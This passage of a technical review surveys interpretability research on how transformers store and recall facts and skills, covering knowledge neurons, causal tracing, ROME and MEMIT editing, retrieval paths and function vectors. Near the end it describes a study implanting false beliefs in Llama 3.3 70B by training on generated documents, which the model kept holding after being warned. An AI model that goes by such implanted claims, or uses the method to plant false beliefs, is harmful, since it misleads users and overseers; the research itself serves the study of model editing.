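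Here n is the neuron's activation, w is its normal level on that prompt, and P is the probability of the right answer. In practice, they raised the activation from zero to w in 20 steps and measured at each step how much a small further increase would change P. They kept neurons that, for most wordings of the same fact, scored at least a fifth as high as the best one.

This left an average of 4.1 neurons per fact. Setting them to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31 percent. When Dai and colleagues chose neurons simply for being highly active, setting those neurons to zero reduced the probability by only 1.5 percent.

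Dai and colleagues' method practically guaranteed a number as small as four neurons per fact, because they adjusted the threshold for "most wordings" until the average was between two and five. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.2 neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none. Some of the neurons may therefore respond to questions about capitals in general rather than to Dublin.

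Niu and colleagues used the same method to look for grammar in BERT and found neurons that seemed just as specialized. A single neuron turned up for every noun they tested with "these" or "those". Switching it off made plural words like "several" less likely, but it had the same effect on "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns without requiring them. The neuron seemed to track which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

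Changing such neurons often doesn't change the model's answer. On the grammar tests, switching them off reversed at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation on two larger models in which the method changed the answer in 1.7 to 47.9 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that MLP weights store patterns of word use that don't amount to knowledge.

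*Knowledge Localization* (2024) found that two ways of asking about the same fact can point to different neurons. This is a problem for Dai and colleagues' filter, which relies on the assumption that a fact's real neurons are the ones that different wordings share.

These criticisms weaken the idea of a fact neuron more than the idea that MLP layers supply facts. BERT-base has 36,864 MLP neurons. If its layers combine hundreds of them at a time, as the model in the key-value study did, switching off four should rarely change an answer. Whether the stored patterns count as knowledge depends partly on the definition. By the ordinary test, a model has the fact if it reliably completes "The capital of Canada is", even if it does so through a pattern of word use.

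Dai and colleagues found that most of the neurons they linked to facts were in BERT's top layers. This seems to conflict with the results from GPT-2 XL, but the two experiments may have observed different stages of recall. Dai and colleagues measured neurons at the blank, where the model produces its answer, whereas Meng and colleagues found that the effect of the MLPs peaked at the subject. BERT can also attend in both directions, so its layers may not divide the work the way GPT's do.

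### Do newer model families do the same?

Nearly all of this evidence came from older models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with up to 14 billion parameters. The DeepSeek models were smaller Qwen and LLaMA models further trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. For each model, the researchers used 100 facts that it completed correctly and concentrated on the last token of each fact's subject.

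In initial causal tracing experiments, restoring early MLP layers usually had the largest effect on factual recall in GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them, early attention layers also had a large effect, in several cases larger than that of the early MLP layers.

A second test gave a different answer. Choe and colleagues restored a clean vector, then put the corrupted output of either attention or MLP layers back in, choosing the layers where each component's effect was most concentrated. The last two columns show how much of the restored effect this removed:

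| Model | Where tracing found the largest effect | Lost after severing attention | Lost after severing MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Early MLP layers | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Early MLP layers | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Early attention layers | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Early attention layers | None | 84% |

By this measure, Qwen depends on its MLP layers as much as LLaMA does. Choe and colleagues suspect that the test underestimates attention, since information can take another route when one attention layer is blocked. So in a third test, they set a component's output to zero for five layers in a row and counted how many of the model's 50 most likely words were still related to the subject. In most Qwen models, blocking early attention caused a large drop in that number.

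Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers. But early attention also combines the parts of a name, which could explain their results instead. If a model can't combine "Michael" with "Jordan", its MLP layers will look up the wrong person, even if they hold all the facts. One of the paper's checks counts against this explanation. When the researchers repeated the tracing with single-token subjects, which have no parts to combine, Qwen's early attention still had an unusually large effect. However, they repeated only the tracing, and only on four small models. None of the tests changed any weights, so it remains uncertain whether Qwen's attention layers store facts or do something else that recall depends on.

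Models within a family also differ. Early attention also contributed in GPT-2 Large, and in LLaMA-3.2-3B the third test pointed to attention rather than MLP layers. The DeepSeek model built on LLaMA-3.1-8B behaved like LLaMA, so the difference seems to come from the base model, not DeepSeek's training. Choe and colleagues compared the models' MLP width, number of attention heads, type of attention and vocabulary size, but none explained the pattern.

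### Selecting a fact instead of looking it up

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way for a network to store facts, in which the vector for a subject already contains its attributes and the MLP layer only selects the one needed to answer the prompt.

As a simplified example, suppose the vector for Marie Curie has one block of numbers for her birthplace and another for her profession. Given this vector and the relation "born in", the MLP layer sets the profession block to zero and keeps the birthplace block, which gives "Warsaw". The same layer would work for any other person without storing a separate entry for them.

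Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can recall facts in this way if the length of its vectors grows in proportion to R log N, where N is the number of subjects and R is the number of relations. Squaring the number of subjects doubles the length required. Each subject still needs its own vector, so the total number of parameters is about the same, but most of the information is in the table of subject vectors instead of the MLP layer.

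They then tested whether ordinary training leads to this solution by training one-layer models to memorize random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, a model that could adjust its subject vectors learned every fact with vectors of length 128. When they fixed those vectors at random values, so that the other weights had to store the facts, the model needed vectors of length at least 512.

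In the most convincing experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained model, invented a new set of random facts, and rebuilt only the subject vectors to contain them. The model then answered many questions about the new facts correctly. If the MLP layer had been a lookup table, it should have kept giving the old answers or produced nonsense.

The models' mistakes also fit this account. When the vectors were too short to hold everything, 78 to 84 percent of the wrong answers were true of the subject but belonged to a different relation, as if a model had answered "physicist" when asked where Curie was born. Random guessing would produce this kind of mistake 0.37 percent of the time.

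It is much less clear how far this applies to real language models. A name like "Space Needle" spans several tokens, so it has no single entry in the table of token vectors, and the network has to build a vector for it in its early layers. Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on the subject's last token in five pretrained models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. They scored each probe by how highly it ranked the right answer, with 1 meaning always first and 0.5 equivalent to always second. For facts about people, the average score was 0.44 at the start of the network and 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually 50 to 80 percent of the way up. Some of the early score may come from the names themselves, which often suggest a nationality or a language.

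The rise from 0.44 to 0.69 suggests that the layers in between add attributes to the vector, as the fact lookup layers are supposed to do. The two accounts may therefore describe different stages of the same process, with early MLP layers filling in the subject's vector and later layers selecting from it. Ravfogel and colleagues also proved that attention heads can make this selection without any MLP layer, which would fit the third stage of the standard account. But their causal experiments were all on one-layer models, and the probes on pretrained models can't show whether an MLP layer stores a fact or only makes it easier to read.

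## Is a fact kept in one place, and is that the best place to edit it?

One way to check whether an MLP layer stores a fact is to rewrite some of its weights and see whether the fact changes. Meng and colleagues tried this in the same paper that traced the Space Needle fact. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), replaces one fact by changing one matrix in one layer.

### The ROME edit

An MLP layer first turns the incoming vector into a list of neuron activations. A second matrix, W, then turns that list into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME changes only W. It treats the whole list of activations as one key, k, and the output Wk as the value stored under that key. (In the lookup-table account, each neuron has a key and a value of its own.)

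Moving the Space Needle to Paris requires a new matrix W′ that turns the Space Needle's key into a value that leads the model to "Paris", with as little change as possible to the output for other keys. The formula is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- k is the subject's key: the neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over about 50 short random texts placed before the name.
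- v is the new value. Gradient descent adjusts the layer's output until the model answers "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
- C describes the keys that the layer normally receives. It is the sum of each key times its own transpose, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, turns the edit away from directions that ordinary keys use heavily.
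- Λ is the correction, meaning the gap between the new value and the old one, scaled so that W′k comes out as exactly v.
- The raised ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row gives a whole matrix of rank one, hence the method's name.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and two outputs, and W and C are both the identity matrix. Because W is the identity, the layer returns every key unchanged. If k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the old value Wk is (1, 0), the gap v − Wk is (−1, 1) and the divisor is 1, so Λ = (−1, 1). Multiplying Λ, as a column, by the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding this matrix to W gives W′, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

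| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

For any key x, the edit adds Λ times the overlap (C⁻¹k) · x. The key (0, 1) has no overlap with (1, 0), so its output stays the same. The key (1, 1) has an overlap of 1, so it receives the entire correction. If (1, 1) were the key for the Seattle Aquarium, the edit would shift the model's stored location for the aquarium towards Paris, along with the tower's.

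C can prevent some of this. Suppose the layer normally receives the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1). Then C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), C⁻¹k is (1, −1), and the key (1, 1) keeps its old output. But the key (0, 1), which the layer hardly ever receives, now gives (1, 0). With only two dimensions, the edit can't protect both (1, 1) and (0, 1). A real layer has thousands of dimensions, but there are also a great many facts to protect.

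Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their set of about 22,000 false statements. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on nearly every edited prompt and on 96 percent of rewordings. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer was still the more probable one 75 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent before editing. Ordinary training on a single layer also changed the edited answers, but it reduced the rate for similar subjects to 40 percent. In one example, ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model then wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, but its answer about the physicist Robert Millikan's field did not change.

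Edits generalized best when made at the subject's last token in the middle layers. They peaked at layer 18 of 48, close to where tracing had peaked. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that those layers store facts. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit to a layer is only weak evidence that the layer held the old fact.

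### Spreading the change over several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts at once. MEMIT, their version, spreads each change over a range of MLP layers identified using tracing (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds the vector that the subject should have after layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies the rest. Smaller changes to each layer should do less damage to everything else the model has learned.

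MEMIT also drops the requirement that every new value be exact. At each layer it adds

Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K are the new keys and those of R are the gaps between new and old values. With the numbers from the small example, this moves the output for (1, 0) only halfway, to (½, ½). In practice, a weighting inside C sets how far the old facts hold the new ones back.

After 10,000 simultaneous edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7 percent of the edited questions, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0 to 26.6 percent. After 10,000 edits made one at a time with ROME, it gave the new answer to 21.0 percent of the edited questions, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9 percent.

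MEMIT holds up less well when edits are made one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that GPT-J's recall of neighbouring facts steadily worsened under both methods, although ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT. The paper suggests that a model may keep a fact in several layers, so forcing the whole change into one layer makes the model unstable. That is plausible, but spreading an edit over several layers also means changing each layer less, which could do less damage wherever the fact is stored.

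### Spill-over and implied facts

Editing a fact requires choosing what to write and which internal vectors should receive it. *ALOE* (2026) calls the choice of vectors the address problem. In ROME, the address depends on how much two keys overlap, but facts with overlapping keys need not be related in meaning. An edit can therefore change facts it should leave alone and miss facts it should change.

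Suppose someone edits a model so that its answer to which country Rome is in becomes France. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) uses this example to show that other answers should change too, including the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in Rome. But the editor stored the change under the key for "Rome", and a question about the Colosseum may never produce that key, which would leave the model's answer as Italy. An edit can also fail when the sentence is reversed. Meng and colleagues note that editing the Space Needle's location doesn't change how the model completes a sentence about Seattle's iconic landmark, which needs a separate edit.

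How often this goes wrong depends on the editor and the questions. Across several typical editors, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) found that about 62.5 percent of the implied facts changed as they should, but edits also disturbed 64.7 percent of the related facts that should have stayed the same. *SUIT* (2025) tested 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects, which tend to have more consequences. The editors included MEMIT and its successor AlphaEdit, which confines each change to directions that the keys of preserved facts don't use. When an edit added one right answer to a relation that has several, such as a person's siblings, AlphaEdit passed every test of whether the others stayed in place, while MEMIT passed 7 percent. On tests of other facts about the subject, AlphaEdit passed 60 percent and MEMIT 22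 percent. On logical consequences, though, AlphaEdit got only 21 percent right and MEMIT 19 percent, and both scored zero on one of the two kinds of question that combine the edited fact with another fact. Protecting unrelated facts better apparently does little to update the facts that depend on the edit.

Edits may spill over because related entities share a structure inside the model, as well as because their keys overlap. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on invented facts about 2,048 entities arranged in rings, with relations such as "two steps clockwise". The model's internal vectors formed rings too. Using ROME to give one entity a new neighbour distorted the ring, and the damage grew with the distance the entity had to move. The model then made mistakes about entities that had not been edited. Llama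 and Mamba models showed similar distortions after edits to the order of the days of the week. If related entities do share a structure like this, it may be impossible to move one of them alone, however precise the edit is.

### Does tracing show which layer to edit?

Meng and colleagues found that, averaged across facts, tracing effects were largest in roughly the layers where edits worked best. Hase and colleagues asked whether this holds for individual facts. If the model stores one fact at layer 5 and another at layer 17, each should be easiest to change at its own layer.

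They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each one, restoring five MLP layers at a time. Many facts peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Then they used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers and scored the result:

rewrite score = (P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

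If an edit raised "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.97, the score would be 0.95 / 0.98, or about 0.97.

At layer 6, ROME's usual choice in GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also tried to predict the rewrite score statistically from the tracing effect, the choice of layer, or both:

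| Used for the prediction | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once they knew which layer had been edited, the tracing effect added only 0.1 percentage points.

ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so an editor doesn't need to find exactly the right layer, and much of the variation behind the 94.7 percent probably comes from the last layer alone. Scores this high also left little variation for tracing to predict. That can't be the whole explanation, because the result was the same when edits were scored on rewordings or on similar subjects, and when the tests used another dataset or GPT-2 XL.

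They also considered that knowing a fact's location might help more with erasing or strengthening it than with inserting a false one. They tried erasing and strengthening facts, along with two other variants and three more editing methods, including MEMIT. The choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation in editing success on average, and the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 points. Tracing helped most when they trained GPT-J to give the right answer despite a noised subject, which is very close to the tracing experiment itself.

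The study covered short English prompts and two models with up to six billion parameters, and it located facts only by restoring activations or setting them to zero. It doesn't show how well edits to fact lookup layers work when those layers are found by other methods.

Later studies still find that the choice of layer matters, but they make it differently. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses gradients to pick a layer and reports overall results 8.69 percent better than with randomly chosen layers, averaged over three models. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) cites several studies in which editing deeper MLP or attention layers worked better than editing early MLP layers, and lists locating facts as an open problem.

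The best layer to edit can also differ a lot between facts. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) examined edits made in English that should also have applied in other languages. For 82 facts in Llama 3.1 8B, it measured the mismatch at seven layers, meaning how much of the change needed in the second language lay outside the direction of the English edit. For Hindi, the layer with the least mismatch ranged from 4 to 24, and no layer was best for more than 27 facts. Even using the best layer for each fact left most of the mismatch.

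### The same comparison in diffusion language models

All the models discussed so far, except BERT, generate text from left to right. Masked diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, and every position can attend to every other. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) compared two of them, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion), with left-to-right models of the same size.

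In all four models, causal tracing pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. The peaks were lower and broader in the diffusion models. Qwen2.5 and Dream, which is based on Qwen2.5, also showed a smaller effect in early attention layers, as Choe and colleagues had found in Qwen models.

Park and Jo then edited four neighbouring layers at a time, moving this window up through each diffusion model and measuring how often the edits succeeded at each position. In LLaDA, ranking the positions by edit success gave almost the same order as ranking them by tracing effect, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was only 0.33 in Dream, where tracing effects fell off after the early-to-middle layers but edits kept working well in much higher layers.

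The 0.98 result need not contradict Hase and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Park and Jo compared averages for each group of layers, and they used one set of facts for tracing and another for editing. Their result shows that layers with large tracing effects in LLaDA are usually good layers to edit, but not whether a fact that traces to layer 12 is easiest to edit at layer 12. In Dream, even the averages disagree. With only two models compared, it is hard to say which case is more typical. Park and Jo chose their edit layers by trying them out.

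They also found that edits can fail for a reason unrelated to the choice of layers. When the new answer grew from one token to four, LLaDA's success rate fell from 92 to 27 percent, while Llama 3 8B's fell only from 98 to 89 percent. They had prepared the edit with the whole answer blank, but LLaDA fills in a long answer piece by piece, so most of its steps start from a partly completed answer. Preparing the edit on partly completed answers as well raised success to 73 percent without changing which layers they edited, so a failed edit is poor evidence that the editor chose the wrong place.

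### Several layers and more than one route

Tracing may be a poor guide for individual facts because there is no single layer to find. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers that must process a subject's name before a model can answer. They used Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each model, they chose 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly with a one-token answer.

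One of their examples is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", where the answer is "German". The procedure goes like this:

1. Find the layer where work on the name can stop. The researchers copy Merkel's vectors from one layer into all the layers above it, so that nothing more happens to them, and look for the lowest layer at which the model still answers "German".
2. Run the model on the same prompt about Bill Gates, where the answer is "English", and save the vectors at his name.
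3. Go back to Merkel and start skipping layers. The researchers feed her starting vectors directly into a higher layer and put Gates's vectors in the layers they have skipped. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need Merkel's vectors in those layers.
4. Keep the longest jump that works, and repeat from there until the path reaches the stopping layer or no longer needs further processing.

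In their illustration, the stopping layer is 9. Jumping into layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but jumping into layer 4 works, and from there the path can jump to layer 8. The search produces a list of layers that are enough for the right answer. To look for a second path, they ran the search again without the stopping layer as a limit, so it could make longer jumps and finish at a higher layer.

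They found a different second path for 80.1 percent of the prompts in Llama and 82.7 percent in Qwen. The averages below count the first layer as layer 0, and path length includes the starting vectors:

| | Llama 3.1 8B, main path | Llama 3.1 8B, alternative | Qwen3 8B, main path | Qwen3 8B, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer where the path ends | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| Path length | 5.9 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
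| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

On average, recall at the subject's name is complete by about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen, although some facts take until layer 15 or even 20. This fits the older finding that recall happens in early-to-middle layers. Nearly all the paths needed more than one layer. A third of Llama's main paths and 79 percent of Qwen's skipped at least one layer, so the layers involved are often not consecutive.

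"Complete" here means only that the model needs no further processing of the name; the answer may not yet be readable as a word. Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, used the logit lens to look for the layer at which the first token of a correct answer enters the model's ten most likely next tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, 86 percent of correct answers did not enter the top ten before the final layer, and across five model families that share ranged from about 27 to 93 percent. Someone relying on the logit lens would place these facts near the end of the network, while Hochman and colleagues would place the important work near the beginning.

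The vector at the stopping layer also doesn't always contain everything the model needs. When Hochman and colleagues supplied that vector to the layers above but put Gates's vectors in all the layers below, Llama got 44.5 percent of the answers wrong and Qwen 56.1 percent. Other tokens in the prompt had evidently also been using Merkel's vectors from those lower layers. In about a third of prompts, the researchers could join the beginning of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer, which suggests that different layers can do some of the same work.

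Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts across many layers, with much redundancy. Their results clearly count against the idea that one layer does everything. But a layer can be necessary without holding any part of the fact. They acknowledge that a layer on the path might retrieve part of the answer, prepare the name for retrieval, or convert what another layer has retrieved into a usable form. They tested whole layers, including attention, so some of the steps may just combine "Angela" with "Merkel".

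The alternative paths are harder to interpret. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses them in normal runs or they are leftovers from training that work only when someone forces the model through them. The depth of these paths also depends on the procedure. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with Merkel's most recent vectors instead of Gates's, the average end of Llama's alternative path moved from layer 13.9 to 17.7, while the main path hardly moved. The search may also have missed many other paths, because it takes the longest available jump each time and doesn't try every combination.

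Hochman and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between tracing and editing arises because recalling a fact takes several steps. If so, an edit can change the answer by interfering with any step the model needs, whether or not the fact is stored there.

### Why an edit can work away from the fact

If facts are spread over many layers, that could explain why tracing and editing favour different ones, since each may pick out a different part of the same process. MEMIT's success and the paths in Llama and Qwen are compatible with this. But spreading alone doesn't explain why ROME works so well. If a model had several working copies of "Seattle", rewriting one layer should leave the others in place, and they should compete with "Paris". Yet editing almost any single layer of GPT-J gave the new answer with a score above 96 percent.

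Hase and colleagues point out that tracing shows where activations carry the answer, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter it. This is a good reason not to expect the two methods' results to match closely, but it doesn't explain why edits succeed at so many layers.

That is probably because ROME overrides the old fact without removing it. Gradient descent optimizes v for its effect on the final answer, so v can be strong enough to outweigh everything the other layers contribute. Hase and colleagues propose that one edit can override information built up over five or ten other layers. They found this surprising, since later layers need the right input from earlier ones, and arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers damages it badly. The mixed paths in Llama and Qwen make it a little less surprising, because they show that layers are sometimes interchangeable for a particular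 fact.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a layer could produce a new answer without having stored the old one. Suppose an MLP layer has two neurons. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but it has no effect on the layer's output. The second would push the model towards "Paris" if it were active, but it is 0 for both landmarks. The layer therefore doesn't help the model distinguish between them.

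Now a researcher patches the diagonal direction (1, 1), replacing the Colosseum vector's component in that direction with the Eiffel Tower's. The Eiffel Tower's vector is (1, 0), so the patch changes the Colosseum's from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This activates the second neuron, and the model answers "Paris". The patch works because the diagonal combines the first neuron, which distinguishes the landmarks but doesn't affect the answer, with the second, which affects the answer but is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch of this kind corresponds approximately to a rank-one weight edit. ROME could therefore work by activating a normally unused pathway through a layer, even if that layer had nothing to do with the original fact. They argue that such pathways should be common in MLP layers, although they don't show that every successful ROME edit uses one.

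If an edit overrides a fact without erasing it, the old answer should sometimes come back. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes an edited Llama 3 8B that named the new president when asked to complete "The President of the United States is". When the researchers put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the same prompt, the model went back to its original answer. The paper attributes the reversal to later attention layers, which bring information about the old answer to the last token. The added question contains Biden's name, so some of that information may come from the prompt rather than the weights.

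In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how far edited facts affect a model's other answers. They gave Llama 3.3 70B 24 false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and compared three ways of inserting them. They put the claim in the prompt, edited the weights with AlphaEdit, or trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Then they gave the model tasks that depended on the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

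Models edited with AlphaEdit often picked up one consequence of a claim but didn't apply the claim consistently. Models that only had the claim in their prompt usually applied it, but often gave it up when challenged. Models trained on the documents also usually applied it, and mostly stuck to it even after a warning that their training had included something false. Probing showed that these models often represented the implanted claims like true statements. Claims that contradicted basic science were the main exception. A model trained to use an inverse cube law of gravity applied it to physics problems but could still identify the law as false when asked to find the error in a text.

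The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaEdit, which can only change facts of the form subject, relation and object. Slocum and colleagues had to break several paragraphs of background into single sentences to use it. Still, training on documents changed the model more thoroughly than the other methods did, and it doesn't involve searching for where the fact is stored.

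## Where are skills held, and do they use different parts from facts?

A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt or carry out procedures it learned in training and stored in its weights. Both kinds of skill depend heavily on attention, whereas most of the evidence on facts points to MLP layers. But the division is only partial, and the best evidence for it comes from small models.

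### Picking up a task from the prompt

If a prompt reads "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a capable model will probably answer "late". The prompt doesn't mention opposites, so the model has to infer the task from the examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. The weights don't change, so what the model infers about the task must be in its activations.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, studied where skills are held in models of 6 to 70 billion parameters. They first averaged GPT-J's residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts. Then they gave the model a single word with no examples and added this average at layer 12 of 28. The model produced the right antonym 24.3 percent of the time.

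To get a better vector, they looked for the attention heads that supply the useful part:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for a task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that "hot" might be paired with "short" and the examples no longer reveal the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1.
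4. Measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer, average the result over prompts and tasks, and select the heads with the largest effects.
5. Add up the selected heads' average outputs for one task. The sum is that task's function vector.

This is activation patching, but it uses an average over many prompts instead of a single clean run. Step 4 measures the same indirect effect as causal tracing.

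Todd and colleagues selected 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, most of them in early-to-middle layers. At the last token, these heads attended mainly to the answers in the examples, such as "cold" and "short". Adding the function vector at layer 9 raised GPT-J's accuracy on words given without examples from 5.5 to 57.5 percent, averaged over six tasks that included antonyms, past tenses and capital cities. Adding the averaged residual stream raised it only to 9.5 percent. In Llama 2 70B, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. Todd and colleagues tested only questions the model could answer when given ten examples, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

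The vector also works in ordinary sentences. In sentences that called for a synonym, GPT-J gave an antonym 53 percent of the time with the antonym vector added, compared with 2 percent without it.

Function vectors worked best in early-to-middle layers, and their effect fell sharply in late ones. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put the peak about a third of the way up the network, based on Todd and colleagues' results. In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues searched up to layer 9 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and up to layer 22 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, so "a third" is best treated as a rule of thumb.

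What they added was an account of how one prompt produces its function vector. They let the last token attend to only one example at a time, along with the word in question, and recorded the vector that resulted. The vector for the whole prompt was close to a weighted sum:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v on the right comes from one example, and each w is a weight fitted across a batch of prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the sum pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector (a cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction), and adding it to a prompt without examples recovered most of the real vector's effect.

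Some examples in a prompt count more than others. If the task is to put verbs in the past tense, "let: let" could also be an example of copying, while "make: made" could not. Wang and colleagues tested prompts with ten examples, most of them ambiguous. The heads gave the clear examples 32 percent of the attention when the examples could not exchange information, and 61 percent when they could. This exchange usually improved the resulting function vectors, mainly by changing the queries and keys, which determine where a head attends. Changes in the values, which determine what it copies, sometimes improved the vectors and sometimes made them worse.

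### A function vector selects a task

Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector triggers a procedure but does not carry it out. The antonym vector, for example, cannot work by shifting each word's vector to its opposite, because the same shift would have to turn "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", which is impossible unless the shift is zero. Other parts of the model must therefore treat each word differently once the antonym vector has triggered them. This would also explain why the vector fails in late layers, where too little of the network is left to carry out the procedure.

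A single vector gets the model to name the capitals of many different countries, but the average output of ten heads is unlikely to contain the whole list. The vector probably represents the relation in a stored fact, "capital of", and the model looks up the city in the usual way. The heads that carry the vector matter for the task, but switching them off might leave the model's knowledge of capitals intact.

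Function vectors are much more useful for finding how a model chooses a task than for finding where it stores the procedure. The tasks studied are also very simple, and most have one-word answers, so we can't assume that a few attention heads would be enough to start a long calculation.

### Function vector heads and induction heads

Before function vectors, the main explanation of in-context learning was the induction head, an attention head that attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token. If "Space Needle" has already appeared and the model reaches "Space" again, an induction head makes "Needle" more likely. Researchers can find these heads by giving the model a random sequence of tokens twice and measuring how much each head, during the second pass, attends to the token that followed the current one in the first.

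Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2 percent of heads on each measure and found no overlap between the two groups in seven models, and an overlap of 5 to 15 percent in the other five. The function vector heads were generally in slightly later layers. The two measures were still related, because function vector heads typically scored higher on induction than at least 90 percent of all heads.

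This relationship matters when researchers ablate the heads. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy on tasks demonstrated with ten examples, which seemed to confirm the older explanation. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the test but kept the top function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

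Older studies had also measured in-context learning differently, by comparing how well a model predicted the 500th token of a text with how well it predicted the 50th. This showed how much the model gained from the extra context. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. Researchers using different measures could therefore attribute "in-context learning" to different heads and still be right about what they had measured.

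Some heads also change function during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, and none changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models develop the more complex function vector mechanism, but this remains speculative, and some function vector heads never showed much induction.

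### Training one kind of component at a time

Researchers need to change a model's weights to find out where it keeps a procedure. Peng and colleagues did this with the same kind of 25-million-parameter transformer they used to separate storage from access. They first trained the whole model on 196,000 random sequences and on breadth-first search. It then completed 93 percent of searches correctly on unseen 32-point graphs.

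They measured memory in bits. Each token in a random sequence is one of 2,048 equally likely options, so identifying it takes 11 bits. A sequence has 64 tokens and the model predicts all but the first, which makes 63 × 11 = 693 bits. The amount memorized is

memory = 693 − bits the model still needs

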